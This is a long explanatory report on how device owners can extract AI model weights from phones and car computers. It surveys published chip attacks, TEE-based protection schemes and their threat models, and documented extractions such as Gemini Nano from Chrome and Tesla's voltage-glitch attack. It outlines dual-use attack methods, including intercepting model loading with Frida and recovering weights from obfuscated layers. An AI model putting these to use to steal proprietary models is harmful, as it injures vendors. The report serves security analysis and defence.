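Nothing suggests that AI was used in any of the four chip attacks. It could plausibly speed up the analysis of a copied boot ROM, which was a necessary step in Ledger's work, but it would help less with the steps that involve a coil and a circuit board. If AI mainly makes software attacks cheaper, an owner has less reason to attack the chip, because a flaw in iOS or Android is enough to expose a model in an ordinary app's memory.

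### Attacks that nobody publishes

All of these figures come from people who chose to publish. Companies that sell access to locked phones have good reasons to keep quiet, but the dispute over usbliter8 offers a rare look at one of them. On 7 July 2026 Magnet Forensics, which sells such tools to police and government agencies, sued Paradigm Shift and a former contractor in a US federal court. According to NDTV Profit's *IPhone Hacking Firm Sues Ex-Worker Over Alleged Theft Of Secrets*, Magnet alleges that the contractor worked on the same flaw for months at Magnet, and that Magnet was already using it to get customers into iPhones. Magnet also says that publication alerted Apple and made the flaw less valuable.

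These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. If Magnet's account of its own products is right, paying customers could break the A12 and A13 while no one had published a boot ROM attack on any iPhone newer than the X. Magnet has more than 6,000 customers in 100 countries. A model vendor who judged those chips only by published attacks would have overestimated their security, and a vendor who judges the A14 and later chips that way today may be doing so too.

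Hacking tools do not reliably stay secret either. In a separate case, a former contractor for the US defence company L3Harris was sentenced to more than seven years in prison for stealing hacking tools and selling them to a Russian broker. Once a tool is public, withdrawing it achieves little. The court in the Magnet case ordered Paradigm Shift to take down its article and code by 23 July, but OKDIARIO's *Apple acaba de confirmar una brecha de seguridad en estos modelos* reports that archived copies remain available.

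On the other hand, published cases make phone chips look easier to break than they are, because researchers seldom write up attacks that fail after months of work. Ledger's success on one chip therefore does not show that most phone chips would fail the same test. The published cases put an upper limit on the cost of attacking these particular chips, but they do not establish the average cost of attacking a phone or the chance that a given chip will resist attack.

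The table compares the four attacks. A dash marks a missing figure.

| | Electromagnetic attack (2025) | CVE-2026-20435 (2026) | checkm8 (2019) | usbliter8 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | MediaTek Dimensity 7300 | 35 MediaTek chips | Apple A5 to A11 | Apple A12 and A13, two Apple Watch chips |
| Access | Open phone, bare circuit board | USB | USB, phone in DFU mode | USB, phone in DFU mode |
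| Equipment | Coil, pulse generator, control board, lab power supplies | Laptop | Computer; for the A5, also a small programmable board | Small programmable board |
| Time to develop | About three months | – | – | – |
| Time to repeat | About 2 to 17 minutes on average | About 45 seconds | – | Under 2 seconds |
| Success rate | 0.1–1% per attempt, one attempt a second | – | – | – |
| Result | Full control of the main processor | PIN and decrypted storage | Attacker's code runs before iOS | Attacker's code runs before iOS |
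| Maker's answer | Out of scope for a consumer chip | Fix sent to phone makers in January 2026 | Later chips escape | A14 and later escape; user data stays encrypted |
| What it offers someone after the weights | Potentially everything, after further work on altered start-up software | Models in app storage, and possibly keys that depend on the seed | An altered iOS that can read an app's memory, on old phones only | The same, on iPhones with an A12 or A13 |
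| What it does not offer | A ready-made way to run the vendor's app | Control of the running phone, or keys in a separate security chip | Secrets inside the Secure Enclave | Secrets inside the Secure Enclave |

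## Do research schemes for protecting models on phones count the owner as an attacker?

Most schemes count the owner as an attacker, but only one who controls Android and doesn't open the phone. Recent papers list the phone's user as a possible thief, and their designs should keep working after that user takes over the operating system. They usually don't cover an owner who reads the memory chip directly or disrupts the processor. Several schemes have also failed against an owner who only controls Android, because they left disguised weights where the owner could record them.

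Much of the research concerns model theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works from 2019 to 2025 and found that half of the defences address theft of intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. Designs differ mainly in where the phone computes with the weights: entirely in the TEE, partly outside it, or in a protected virtual machine.

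### The whole model in the TEE

In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe their system as the first attempt to use TrustZone to keep large language models on devices confidential. They worry that "a curious user or a malicious application" will take over the operating system and steal the model.

The simplest design is a trusted app that loads the model and runs it on the main processor. This was very slow on the team's test board. A version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes about 8 gigabytes of memory. The TEE cannot reserve that much permanently without leaving too little for other apps, so it has to allocate it for each request. Setup took 11.6 seconds, including up to 4.2 seconds to clear the memory and 0.9 seconds to decrypt the weights. The processor then took 164 seconds to read a prompt of 512 tokens (word fragments) before it could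 start answering.

TZ-LLM shortens the wait by preparing the model while it is already running. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the trusted app knows which weights it will need next. It repeats four steps for each portion:

1. The ordinary operating system clears a block of memory next to the previous one, because TrustZone can protect only a few continuous regions.
2. The same operating system copies encrypted weights from storage into the block.
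3. The TEE extends its protected region over the block, which shuts the operating system out.
4. The trusted app decrypts the weights and computes with them.

The operating system therefore carries out many of the steps but handles only encrypted data. The trusted app also checks what it receives, in case a hostile operating system supplies a forged file.

The neural accelerator was harder to protect. Phones usually leave it in the normal world, and its driver on the test chip has about 60,000 lines of code. Moving the whole driver into the TEE would add many possible flaws to it. Wang and colleagues left the driver in the normal world to handle scheduling and power, and wrote a second driver of about 1,000 lines that only runs secure jobs. Before each secure job, the small driver blocks the normal world from the accelerator's controls, waits for any ordinary job to finish, and then gives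 the accelerator access to protected memory. If these steps happened in a different order, an owner could start an ordinary job that copies the weights out as soon as the accelerator gains access.

On three sets of realistic prompts, TZ-LLM cut the wait for the first token by 76% to 91% compared with the simple design, and produced later tokens 1% to 23% faster. Compared with an unprotected model that was also loaded from storage, the first token took 5% to 28% longer and later tokens came 1% to 5% more slowly. The tests used a small computer with a Rockchip processor running OpenHarmony, so speeds on an Android phone could differ. Still, the results remove much of the old argument that a whole language model is too slow for a TEE.

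### What TZ-LLM trusts

TZ-LLM's security depends on the TEE's operating system, the small accelerator driver, the trusted app that runs the model, the monitor at EL3 and the hardware. It does not depend on Android, which runs in the normal world, or even on other trusted apps. An owner with full control of the normal world can read the storage, direct other components to access protected memory and send the TEE false addresses. TZ-LLM has a defence against each of these attacks.

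Their threat model then excludes physical attacks that read the contents of memory, on the grounds that TrustZone does not encrypt memory and future hardware can. It also excludes side channels, such as clues from timing or power use. They acknowledge that their design reveals the sizes of the model's parts and how long each secure job runs, which may give away the model's structure but not its weights.

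The memory exclusion matters more here than for an ordinary trusted app. A payment app keeps a few secrets in protected memory, whereas TZ-LLM keeps gigabytes of decrypted weights there while the model is answering. It can also leave some of the weights there afterwards to speed up the next request, which gives an owner with the right equipment more time to read them.

### Exposed weights and public models

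Before TZ-LLM, most researchers assumed that they had to leave part of the model outside the TEE. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that shielding an entire model can make it run up to 50 times slower. The partial schemes it examines kept only some of the model in the TEE, such as the last layer, the first four layers or the largest 1% of the weights, and ran the rest on a graphics processor in the normal world. The schemes' designers assumed that a thief could learn little from the exposed part.

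That assumption ignores how vendors usually build models. Many start with a public model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on private data. The private weights therefore resemble public ones that anyone can download. An attacker can use the resemblance in three steps:

1. Find the public model with the same structure.
2. Replace its weights with the vendor's wherever those are exposed.
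3. Question the vendor's model and train the hybrid on the answers, using less than 1% as many examples as the vendor's training data.

The third step works even if the TEE hides everything, because the owner can always query the model. Researchers call this a black-box attack, and they consider a scheme's protection as good as possible if attackers can't make a better copy than this attack produces.

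Zhang and colleagues tested one scheme from each of five families. Copies stolen from the partially shielded models were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as black-box copies, compared with 4.24 times for copies stolen from unprotected models. Partial shielding therefore removed only about 10% to 15% of the accuracy a thief gains by having full access instead of black-box access.

The schemes failed because fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, so no small part chosen afterwards contains everything private. The right part to protect also varied between models and datasets, so a setting that worked for one model could fail for another.

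Zhang and colleagues' own design, TEESlice, reverses the order. It leaves a public model unchanged outside the TEE and trains small private additions that run inside, so the exposed weights contain nothing secret. This only helps a vendor that builds on a public model, because a model trained from scratch has no public part to leave outside.

### Choosing which parts to hide

Newer partial schemes choose the hidden part more carefully. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, score each tensor, a block of weights within a layer, by roughly

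criticality = importance × (1 − similarity)

Importance measures how much the tensor contributed to training. Similarity compares which parts of an image the private and public models respond to at that point in the network. A tensor with high importance gets a low score if it behaves as it does in the public model, because the thief effectively has it already. The designers then simulate a thief and hide tensors until the stolen copy is at most about one percentage point better than a black-box copy.

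On average, TensorShield ran 5.85 times as fast as schemes that protect every layer. Its threat model assumes that the attacker controls everything on the device except the TEE and fully knows the protection method. It also assumes that the TEE keeps its contents private, and it excludes side channels. The security result also depends on how well the simulated thief uses the exposed tensors. A real attacker with a better method might do better, and the vendor could not change the weights already on people's phones.

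*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which names the end user as the threat, applies a similar idea to language models. Vendors often fine-tune these by adding small sets of weights, called adapters, to a large, otherwise unchanged model. The usual defence puts every adapter in the TEE, which involves a lot of traffic between the two worlds. AegisGuard adds noise to the adapters during training to find which ones help a thief most, then shields and shrinks only those. The stolen copies reached about 39% accuracy, the same as when the TEE shielded everything, and the model answered two to three times as fast as under earlier schemes.

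### Disguising the weights

Other schemes store an altered version W′ of a weight table W in ordinary memory. For an input X, the graphics processor calculates XW′, and the TEE converts the result to XW.

The correction has to take little computation. Adding a random table R to W would hide W well, but the TEE would then have to subtract XR, which takes as much work as calculating XW itself. Designers therefore disguise W in simpler ways, and attackers have repeatedly found that these leak information about it.

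Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, attacked one such shortcut. In the design they studied, the TEE adds random noise m to an input a before the graphics processor sees it, and later subtracts the effect of the noise:

(a + m)W − mW = aW

Calculating mW for fresh noise at every request is too slow. The TEE instead prepares a small number K of noise patterns in advance, together with their effects, and mixes them in random proportions:

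m = α₁m₁ + α₂m₂ + … + α_K m_K

Each mixture looks new, but they all lie in the same K-dimensional subspace of a space with thousands of dimensions. An attacker who records enough requests can find that subspace and separate the noise from the data, which reveals the secret order in which the scheme shuffled the weights.

The attack recovered the secrets of one layer of an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The attacker doesn't need a public model, so a vendor that trained its model from scratch would be no safer. Saini and colleagues break the scheme even though they assume a perfect TEE, free from physical attacks and side channels.

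A broader attack followed in September. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that the disguises in seven published schemes are all special cases of one formula:

W′ = (W + S + L) D Π

S changes a few scattered weights. L adds a mask with a simple repeating structure. D multiplies each column of the table by its own number, and Π shuffles the columns.

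None of these operations does much to hide a column's direction. For example, doubling a column with just two weights, 3 and 4, gives 6 and 8, which are in the same proportion. If the public model has a column with weights 3.1 and 3.9, an attacker can match it to the doubled column wherever the shuffle has put that column. Real columns contain hundreds of weights or more, so accidental matches are unlikely.

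The attack, called Collapse, first lines up several masked versions of the same table. Some schemes change the mask regularly to stop an observer from accumulating information, but Collapse exploits these changes by comparing four versions to separate the mask from the weights. It then matches the columns to the public model and repairs the remaining errors with a little training.

Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on five schemes, using four models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The stolen copies averaged 90% to 91% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for black-box copies and 91.1% for a thief who had the undisguised weights. Collapse therefore recovered about 98% of the advantage of full access over black-box access. The tests used classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, so they do not measure how well a stolen model would write.

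One of the five, ArrowCloak, dates from 2025 and was designed to resist an earlier attack that compared column directions. Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that also mixes columns and rows. This disguise brought the stolen copies down to 62.2% on average, but they tested it only against the original Collapse and do not claim that it would withstand an attack designed to defeat it.

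An attacker can break these schemes without a laboratory. Zhou and colleagues explicitly treat the device owner, whom the schemes are meant to stop, as the attacker. The owner only has to record what passes through ordinary memory.

### Amulet and the meaning of "trusted memory"

Collapse has not been tried on Amulet, which uses a heavier disguise. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, multiply each table of weights by random tables on both sides:

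W′ = P W Q

Every number in the result blends many of the original weights, so no column keeps its direction. The TEE creates this disguise once, before anyone uses the model. After that, it only disguises each input and restores each final answer, because the layers in between work directly on disguised data. Mao and colleagues also give a mathematical proof that the disguised model leaks nothing about the original weights. Amulet takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model. TZ-LLM's slowdown is much smaller, but it was measured on different hardware and models.

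Amulet's attacker is "a malicious user" who controls the operating system, the graphics processor and external memory, where the weights are disguised. The threat model assumes that nobody can read the TEE's trusted memory, which the TEE uses to decrypt the original model and store the tables P and Q. It therefore covers an owner who taps the memory chip only if tapping the chip doesn't expose the trusted memory.

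Whether the assumption holds depends on the hardware. To illustrate how the server checks a device, Mao and colleagues use Intel's SGX, which encrypts its protected memory. But Intel had already dropped SGX from consumer devices, as Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025) note in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*. On a TrustZone phone, the TEE's memory is not encrypted, so an owner who can read the memory chip could copy P and Q and undo the disguise.

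A threat model can therefore exclude physical attacks without mentioning them. *TZ-LLM* states the exclusion openly, but *Amulet* and *TensorShield* just assume that the TEE is unreadable, and *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026), which proposes a disguise for image-recognition models, assumes a "perfectly secure" one. These papers assume that the owner can see everything in a graphics processor in the normal world but nothing in the TEE on the same chip.

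### A protected virtual machine

*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues) avoids the TEE's limits by running the model in a protected virtual machine. It extends pKVM, the hypervisor behind Android's protected virtual machines, to let the virtual machine use the neural accelerator. During that use, the hypervisor blocks other components from the virtual machine's memory, and it wipes the accelerator before anything else can use it. The virtual machine runs the manufacturer's accelerator software unchanged, which TrustZone's specialised operating systems cannot do.

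Six small image and text models each took at most 6% longer to run with ASGARD than without protection. One ran slightly faster because ASGARD also reorganised the work. All six were far smaller than the language models in TZ-LLM's tests.

ASGARD does not run on a phone whose owner has unlocked the bootloader. Its virtual machine boots only if the bootloader is locked, the platform is genuine and the model provider has signed the software. The vendor's server then checks an attestation before it sends the model. An owner could still exploit a flaw in Android on a locked phone, but the hypervisor should keep that owner out of the virtual machine.

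Moon and colleagues assume an attacker who uses software in the normal world, and they call the resulting scheme "software-secure". They exclude physical tampering with the accelerator or its wiring. They also exclude side channels, although they note that the known side-channel attacks that recover actual weights tend to need physical access, which the phone's owner has.

ASGARD's protection also depends on everything in TrustZone's secure world being trustworthy, because the secure world can read the virtual machine's memory. The attack on Qualcomm's TEE that O'Donoghue described would therefore also expose a model protected by ASGARD.

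Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which includes the Realm Management Extension, would remove that weakness. It places virtual machines in a "realm" world that neither Android nor the secure world can read, and it encrypts their memory. Moon and colleagues say that moving ASGARD to CCA would protect models from physical probing of memory.

Abdollahi and colleagues tested this kind of design in Arm's simulator because no compatible hardware was available when they wrote in 2025. Running eight models inside a realm took at most 22% more processor instructions than running them in an ordinary virtual machine. They call that figure preliminary because the simulator does not reproduce a real chip's timing.

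The paper's threat model treats the phone's user as someone who might steal the model. The paper describes physical and side-channel attacks as significant threats, but excludes them and assumes the hardware can be trusted. Its threat model therefore leaves out an owner with physical tools, even though the architecture encrypts memory.

### Is physical attack a separate problem?

Wang and colleagues justify excluding physical attacks by calling them "orthogonal" to TZ-LLM, meaning that defenses against them can be developed separately. They expect later phones to encrypt memory, when the same software would run on more secure hardware.

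There are good reasons to focus on software attacks. Encrypting memory doesn't protect a model if Android can obtain the decrypted weights, so a scheme has to block software attacks in any case. Software attacks are also easier to share than attacks that involve opening a phone. ASGARD explains in some detail how its design would carry over to CCA.

Unlike most schemes, GuardiaNN, which Choi and colleagues presented in 2022, addresses cold boot attacks. It works in TrustZone and uses the processor chip's own memory and encryption hardware, so the decrypted weights need not be stored in the separate memory chip. Doing the same job in software is possible, but slow for a large model. Moon and colleagues list GuardiaNN among the designs that do not use an accelerator.

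A rough calculation shows why a language model needs something faster. The model uses nearly all its weights for every token, and TZ-LLM's board took 0.9 seconds to decrypt 8 gigabytes. Decrypting that much for each token would take about three minutes for a 200-token answer. Hardware that encrypts memory decrypts the data as it passes through, and the paper is right that the memory problem should be solved there.

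Their defence is also weaker because a vendor has to ship its model on the phones people already own, and because the weights are the same on all of them. Better hardware in next year's phones does not protect the copies on this year's, unless the vendor refuses to support the older phones.

Memory encryption also protects against only one kind of physical attack. TZ-LLM relies on secure boot to ensure that the monitor and the TEE are genuine. An attacker who takes over the boot ROM, as Ledger's engineers did, could start an altered monitor that reads the weights despite the encryption. CCA also depends on secure boot, since its monitor can read the memory of every other world. TZ-LLM does not discuss fault injection in its threat model, and "future hardware" that only encrypts memory would not prevent it.

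A narrower threat model is reasonable for a research prototype, but a vendor who reads only the opening of a paper may overestimate the protection. TZ-LLM claims in its abstract to reduce the leakage of models "to end users", but its threat model excludes attacks that some end users can carry out. More exactly, it protects the model from an owner who attacks through software, which is already a considerable improvement on keeping the weights in an ordinary app's memory.

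In the table below, "yes" means that the authors plan for the attack. It does not mean that the scheme has withstood it.

| Design | Owner who controls the operating system | Owner who reads the memory chip | Owner who disturbs the chip or uses side channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM (Wang and colleagues): whole model in the TEE | Yes | No; left to future hardware | Side channels excluded; fault injection not discussed |
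| TensorShield (Sun and colleagues): critical parts hidden | Yes | Only outside the TEE, which they assume is secure | Side channels excluded |
| AegisGuard (Wang and colleagues): selected adapters in the TEE | Yes; names the end user | Depends on the TEE | Depends on the TEE |
| Amulet (Mao and colleagues): whole model disguised | Yes | Disguised weights only; assumes TEE memory is unreadable | Assumes the TEE reveals nothing |
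| ConvShatter (Zheng and colleagues): disguised image models | Yes | Only outside the TEE, which they assume is perfect | Assumes a perfect TEE |
| ASGARD (Moon and colleagues): protected virtual machine | Yes, on locked phones | No; CCA would add this | No |
| Realm on Arm's CCA (Abdollahi and colleagues) | Yes | Excluded, although CCA encrypts memory | No |
| GuardiaNN (Choi and colleagues): on-chip memory | Yes, through TrustZone | Yes, for cold boot attacks | On-chip memory alone does not prevent this |

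## What models have owners already taken from their devices?

In most documented cases, people copied models from their own devices with ordinary software, because the vendors had left the weights in files or memory that the security hardware did not protect. The main exception is Tesla's driving computer. Researchers in Berlin broke its secure boot by disturbing the supply voltage, and they say an attacker can extract the key that protects its weights.

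### Models in ordinary apps

In *SoK*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on copying models from devices and tried the published tools on real apps. They searched about 210,000 Android app packages, dating from 2020 onwards, with ModelXray, a tool that unpacks an app, looks for model files and checks whether they are readable. Anyone with a computer can do this without a phone.

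The search found about 16,500 models, but many apps contained the same file, so only about 3,000 were distinct. ModelXray recovered plaintext copies of 48.8% of all the models but only 33.8% of the distinct ones. On average, each distinct plaintext model appeared about eight times, and each of the others about four. A model that many apps share may well be public, and leaving a public model unprotected does no harm. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how often vendors expose their own work, though it may also include some public models.

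Nayan and colleagues also describe two older surveys. In 2019 Xu and colleagues found 211 models in 16,500 apps from Google Play. Developers had obfuscated 39.2% of them and encrypted 19.2%. In 2021 ModelXray's developers found that between 34% and 76% of models had no protection, depending on the app store. The surveys' samples differ too much to show a trend, but the share of readable models in the 2024 sample rose from 2020 to 2023.

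Encrypting a one-megabyte model on a Pixel 6 took 0.05 seconds and decrypting it took 0.02, so slow encryption does not explain the lack of protection. Nayan and colleagues suspect that the available tools don't suit most developers. Many of these tools work only with one company's products, and the few research tools concentrate on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Only about 7% of the models the researchers collected were pure TensorFlow models.

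### Reading an encrypted model from memory

In these surveys, protecting a model usually means encrypting or scrambling its file. Samsung's Knox and Apple's Core ML both offer such encryption, but it lasts only until the app loads the model.

*Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes how an owner can copy the model at that point. The owner first gets privileged access to the phone, for example by rooting it. They then use Frida, a free tool for inspecting and changing programs as they run, to intercept the function that loads the model and copy the data. Most of the software that runs models on phones is open source, so this function is easy to find. Extra encryption doesn't prevent this. The memory tool that accompanied ModelXray in 2021 recovered models protected by three layers of encryption.

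That method worked often in 2021. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on reverse-engineering compiled models, the 2021 researchers found that 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models, and that 66% of the protected ones could still be extracted. If the 66% held for all the protected apps, the share of apps with recoverable models was

0.41 + 0.59 × 0.66 ≈ 0.80

or about 80%.

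Later attempts with the same tool did much worse. Nayan and colleagues had only 27 different encrypted models in file formats the tool can handle. They tried it on ten of these, picked at random, and did not recover a single complete, useful model. If the method still worked two times in three, the chance of ten failures in a row would be roughly 1 in 50,000.

Security hardware does not seem to have caused these failures, though. The tool could not attach to some apps, and others never ran their models during the test. Some apps required a phone number from a particular country, and banking apps required a local bank account. These sign-up requirements can stop a researcher who is testing many apps, but not an owner who already has an account with the bank.

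*THEMIS* (2025), which proposes watermarks for models on phones, reports that the 2021 method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models in a pilot on several apps. Some of the recovered files lacked information about the model's inputs and outputs. Other apps used an unfamiliar decryption function, so the tool copied memory that did not contain the model. The researchers then traced which functions each app called while its model was running. An owner who wants one particular model can do the same, which is easier than building a tool for every app.

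A thief also has to work out how to use the model, for example what kind of image it takes as input and what its outputs mean. DeMistify, another tool that *NeuroDeX* describes, avoids much of this work by reusing the parts of the app that surround the model. It ran 82.73% of the models, but this doesn't mean that 82.73% were unprotected.

### Models that Google and Apple ship

Small app developers may not have access to a phone's security hardware. Google and Apple do, but they have not used it to protect every AI model.

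SafetyCore is a Google component that classifies images on Android phones so that apps can warn about sensitive content. *Breaking SafetyCore* recovered the component's model from stored files, without having to intercept anything in memory. Google runs its Play Protect classifiers in a protected virtual machine, but it evidently does not consider every model worth that effort.

Apple's operating systems contain hundreds of models for tasks such as sorting text messages and analysing photos. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) catalogues them. The researchers took the models from Apple's firmware archives, an iPhone X and a jailbroken virtual device running iOS 26.1. The work is tedious because Apple does not document the file format and the files are scattered across dozens of folders. Apple signs the archives, but the signature does not hide their contents.

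In 2025 a GitHub user called BlueFalconHD published decrypted copies of the safety files for Apple's generative models. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, trebligdivad, said one file contained many rules about death, as well as rules for capitalising Apple's brand names. The files hold lists of words and phrases rather than model weights, so the case shows that Apple's encryption failed to keep the lists secret, but not that anyone has copied Apple's language model. Apple does not appear to have commented.

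Google's Gemini Nano is the clearest case of a copied language model, though the copy came from a PC. Google distributes the model with its Chrome browser as well as on phones. *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that a 2024 test version of Chrome kept the weights in an ordinary file, weights.bin, in the user's Windows folder. The uploader included a short web page that runs the file with MediaPipe, Google's public software for running models. Another user, wave-on-discord, posted a 1.78-gigabyte copy under the title *gemini-nano*.

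Chrome still manages the model as a file on the user's disk. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser chooses a larger or smaller version to suit the computer's graphics processor and downloads a complete new model at every update. An owner can therefore copy each new version. Chrome deletes the model when disk space runs low, but it can't delete a copy saved elsewhere.

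Google has said little about copying. In May 2026, after rumours that weights.bin was spyware, it gave a statement explaining what the model is for and how users can remove it. The statement, quoted in Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), does not mention secrecy.

Google may not consider these copies much of a loss. Chou and Chang (2026) write in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* that Gemini Nano 4 is built on Gemma 4, an open model whose weights anyone can download. Google may have trained the phone version further, but much of what a thief would get is already public.

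Google does not support at least one Gemini Nano feature on phones with unlocked bootloaders. This restriction does little to protect the weights if the PC version is similar, because anyone who wants them can take them from Chrome instead.

### Tesla's driving computer

Of the cases here, only Tesla's Autopilot used hardware to protect the weights. The car computer's current chip is based on Samsung's Exynos, a family also used in phones, and the computer starts up through a chain of signature checks like a phone's.

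Researchers from the Technical University of Berlin first broke into the third generation of the computer, known as HW3. In the summary of their December 2023 talk, CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat*, they say the hardware's security protects the code and models from competitors but also keeps crash investigators from accessing the car's recordings. They bought a circuit board from a scrap dealer and spent a few hundred euros on tools, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*.

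Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) explains the attack. A security processor on the chip checks each piece of start-up software and has its own power supply line. The researchers briefly short-circuited that line during a check, which made the chip accept a recovery version of Linux that allows remote login. They needed several months to adjust the circuit, and the short circuit had to fall within a 25-microsecond window.

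Voltage glitching a Tesla Autopilot computer gave researchers code, user data and a key unique to that computer. Keysight adds that they obtained some of Tesla's intellectual property, but that encryption protected other data. Keysight does not identify any model weights among the material. Tesla had not responded publicly when Halfacree (2024) wrote *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers*.

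The team later attacked the next generation, HW4, as described by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, in *Glitching AP4*. They had to remove more components from the board, but Tesla had added no new defences against the attack. They recorded 292 successes in 60,083 attempts, at about 33 attempts per second. One success therefore took about 206 attempts, or

206 / 33 ≈ 6 seconds

on average. They measured this on a single chip, with the board already prepared.

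Tesla's scheme for the weights resembles what a careful phone vendor might build:

1. The car's computer requests the weights from Tesla's server, which supplies them in encrypted form.
2. The server also sends the weight key, encrypted for that computer and signed by Tesla.
3. A small processor on the chip decrypts the weight key, encrypts it again under a key tied to the chip, and stores the result.
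4. When the car needs the model, the chip decrypts the weights inside secure memory that belongs to the AI accelerator. The decrypted weights never leave that memory.

The third step is the weak point because the decrypted weight key is briefly in the small processor's memory, where an attacker who has taken over the start-up chain can read it. Tesla kept the chip's root key in a slot that only the encryption engine can use, and that key seems safe. But an attacker who has the weight key doesn't need the root key. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend keeping keys in such slots wherever possible.

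The slides list the weight key as something an attacker can extract, and describe the attack as a threat to Tesla's weights in particular. An attacker with the key and the encrypted download should be able to decrypt the weights easily on another computer. The slides document that the protection around the key was defeated, but they do not show decrypted weights or a copied model running elsewhere, so theft of the model itself is not yet documented.

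### Unguarded weights and defeated hardware

The table separates the cases by whether hardware protected what people took. A dash means that no public response is known.

| Case | What people took | Hardware protection | Access needed | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable models in Android apps | About a third of the different models in the 2024 sample | None | The app package | – |
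| Encrypted models in Android apps | Many in 2021; mixed results since | None while the model is running | Control of the running app, usually on a rooted phone | – |
| SafetyCore | An image model | None that affected the copying | Stored files | – |
| Apple's built-in models | Hundreds of small models | None that affected the copying | Firmware archives or a jailbroken device | – |
| Apple's safety files | Word and phrase rules, no weights | Encrypted files; any role for hardware is unclear | Not established | – |
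| Gemini Nano in Chrome | A language model's weights | None | The user's own folder on a PC | A statement about storage and removal |
| Tesla HW3 | Code, user data and a device key | Secure boot and some encryption | The circuit board and a voltage attack | No public response by early 2024 |
| Tesla HW4 | Potentially the weight key | Secure boot, encrypted weights and secure accelerator memory | The circuit board and a voltage attack | No new defences since HW3 |

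Apart from Tesla, these cases are evidence of weak deployment and reveal very little about the chips. For example, the tool behind the 66% figure from 2021 copied models from ordinary app memory, so the figure doesn't measure how often TEEs fail.

Nayan and colleagues tried to test how the hardware schemes perform in practice, with little success. Several designs had no public code, and the team allowed up to a week to get each of the others working. ShadowNet, which keeps part of a model in the TEE and disguises the rest, ran only with an emulated TEE and the small models from its own paper. Preparing a model for ShadowNet meant rebuilding it, choosing a disguise, splitting it, generating separate weights for the TEE and writing two programs. The team could not test ShadowNet on the models they had collected from apps.

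The more advanced attacks did not transfer well either. DeepSniffer, which infers a model's structure from its memory traffic, matched its published results but failed on models from real apps. DeepSteal, which recovers weights by disturbing memory cells, supported only four types of hardware, all outdated. Owners have had little reason to improve these tools while simpler methods work.

### Missing tests of protected models

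No one appears to have published an attempt to extract a large language model from a retail phone that keeps the decrypted weights in hardware-protected memory the whole time. The research systems closest to such a phone are prototypes.

This lack of public reports is weak evidence that the protection works. Few such phones exist, if any, and someone who wants a small language model can download an open one or copy Gemini Nano from a PC. Companies such as Magnet may keep their working attacks secret, and a thief who wants the weights for private use has no reason to announce it. The vendor may never notice, because the weights can be copied while the phone is offline.

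Tesla's computer is the closest thing to a proper test. It held a valuable model that nobody could simply copy from a folder, and a small team with cheap tools found a way to get the key.

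## What would it take to build a phone that resists its owner?

A phone maker would have to treat the owner as an attacker from the start, as Microsoft did with the Xbox One. That console went on sale in November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its boot ROM until 2026. The same approach could let a phone resist its owner for years. But Microsoft had advantages that phone makers lack, and copied games are easier to contain than copied model weights. A phone would also have to protect its main memory better than today's servers do. Many measures that keep an owner out also hinder repair, security research and the owner's choices.

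### The Xbox One's threat model

Microsoft's Tony Chen explained the design publicly in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), which notes that nearly every console maker had tried to prevent piracy, but people had still modified every earlier console. The owner is the person most likely to pirate games or cheat. Piracy threatens the whole business because console makers sell the hardware below cost and earn the money back from games, and cheating drives away customers who pay to play online.

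Chen's team trusted only the chip. Its features are so small (a 28-nanometre process) that altering it would cost far more than a pirate could save, according to *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an account of the talk written by the firmware company 3mdeb. An owner can replace anything outside the chip with a device that imitates it, so the design treats whatever the chip reads from the flash storage, the hard drive, the disc drive and even the main memory as untrusted.

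Chen's team also defined success in terms of money, much as Arm had recommended in 2008. A hack had to cost more than ten games, or about $600.

Microsoft had learned from attacks on its earlier consoles. In a review of attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2025) describe how the first Xbox sent a secret start-up key unencrypted between two chips. Microsoft assumed the connection was too fast for amateurs to tap, but hackers soon published the key. On the Xbox 360, attackers disturbed the processor's reset signal so that it accepted altered software. Others got around the write protection on a chip in the disc drive by drilling into the chip's package to cut a wire.

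### How the console protects its games

The Xbox One combined several measures:

- A security processor inside the main chip handles all the secrets, and no other part of the chip can read them. The Xbox 360's main processor could read important secrets, so anyone who took it over got them too.
- Each start-up stage can use only the keys it needs. One key, shared by all the consoles, is out of reach once the boot ROM has finished.
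- A hypervisor runs games, system functions and hardware drivers in separate virtual machines. The chip encrypts each machine's memory with a different key, so data from one machine looks like garbage to another.
- Fuses stop the owner from going back to old software, and the console checks its read-only system files so that a restart returns it to a known state.

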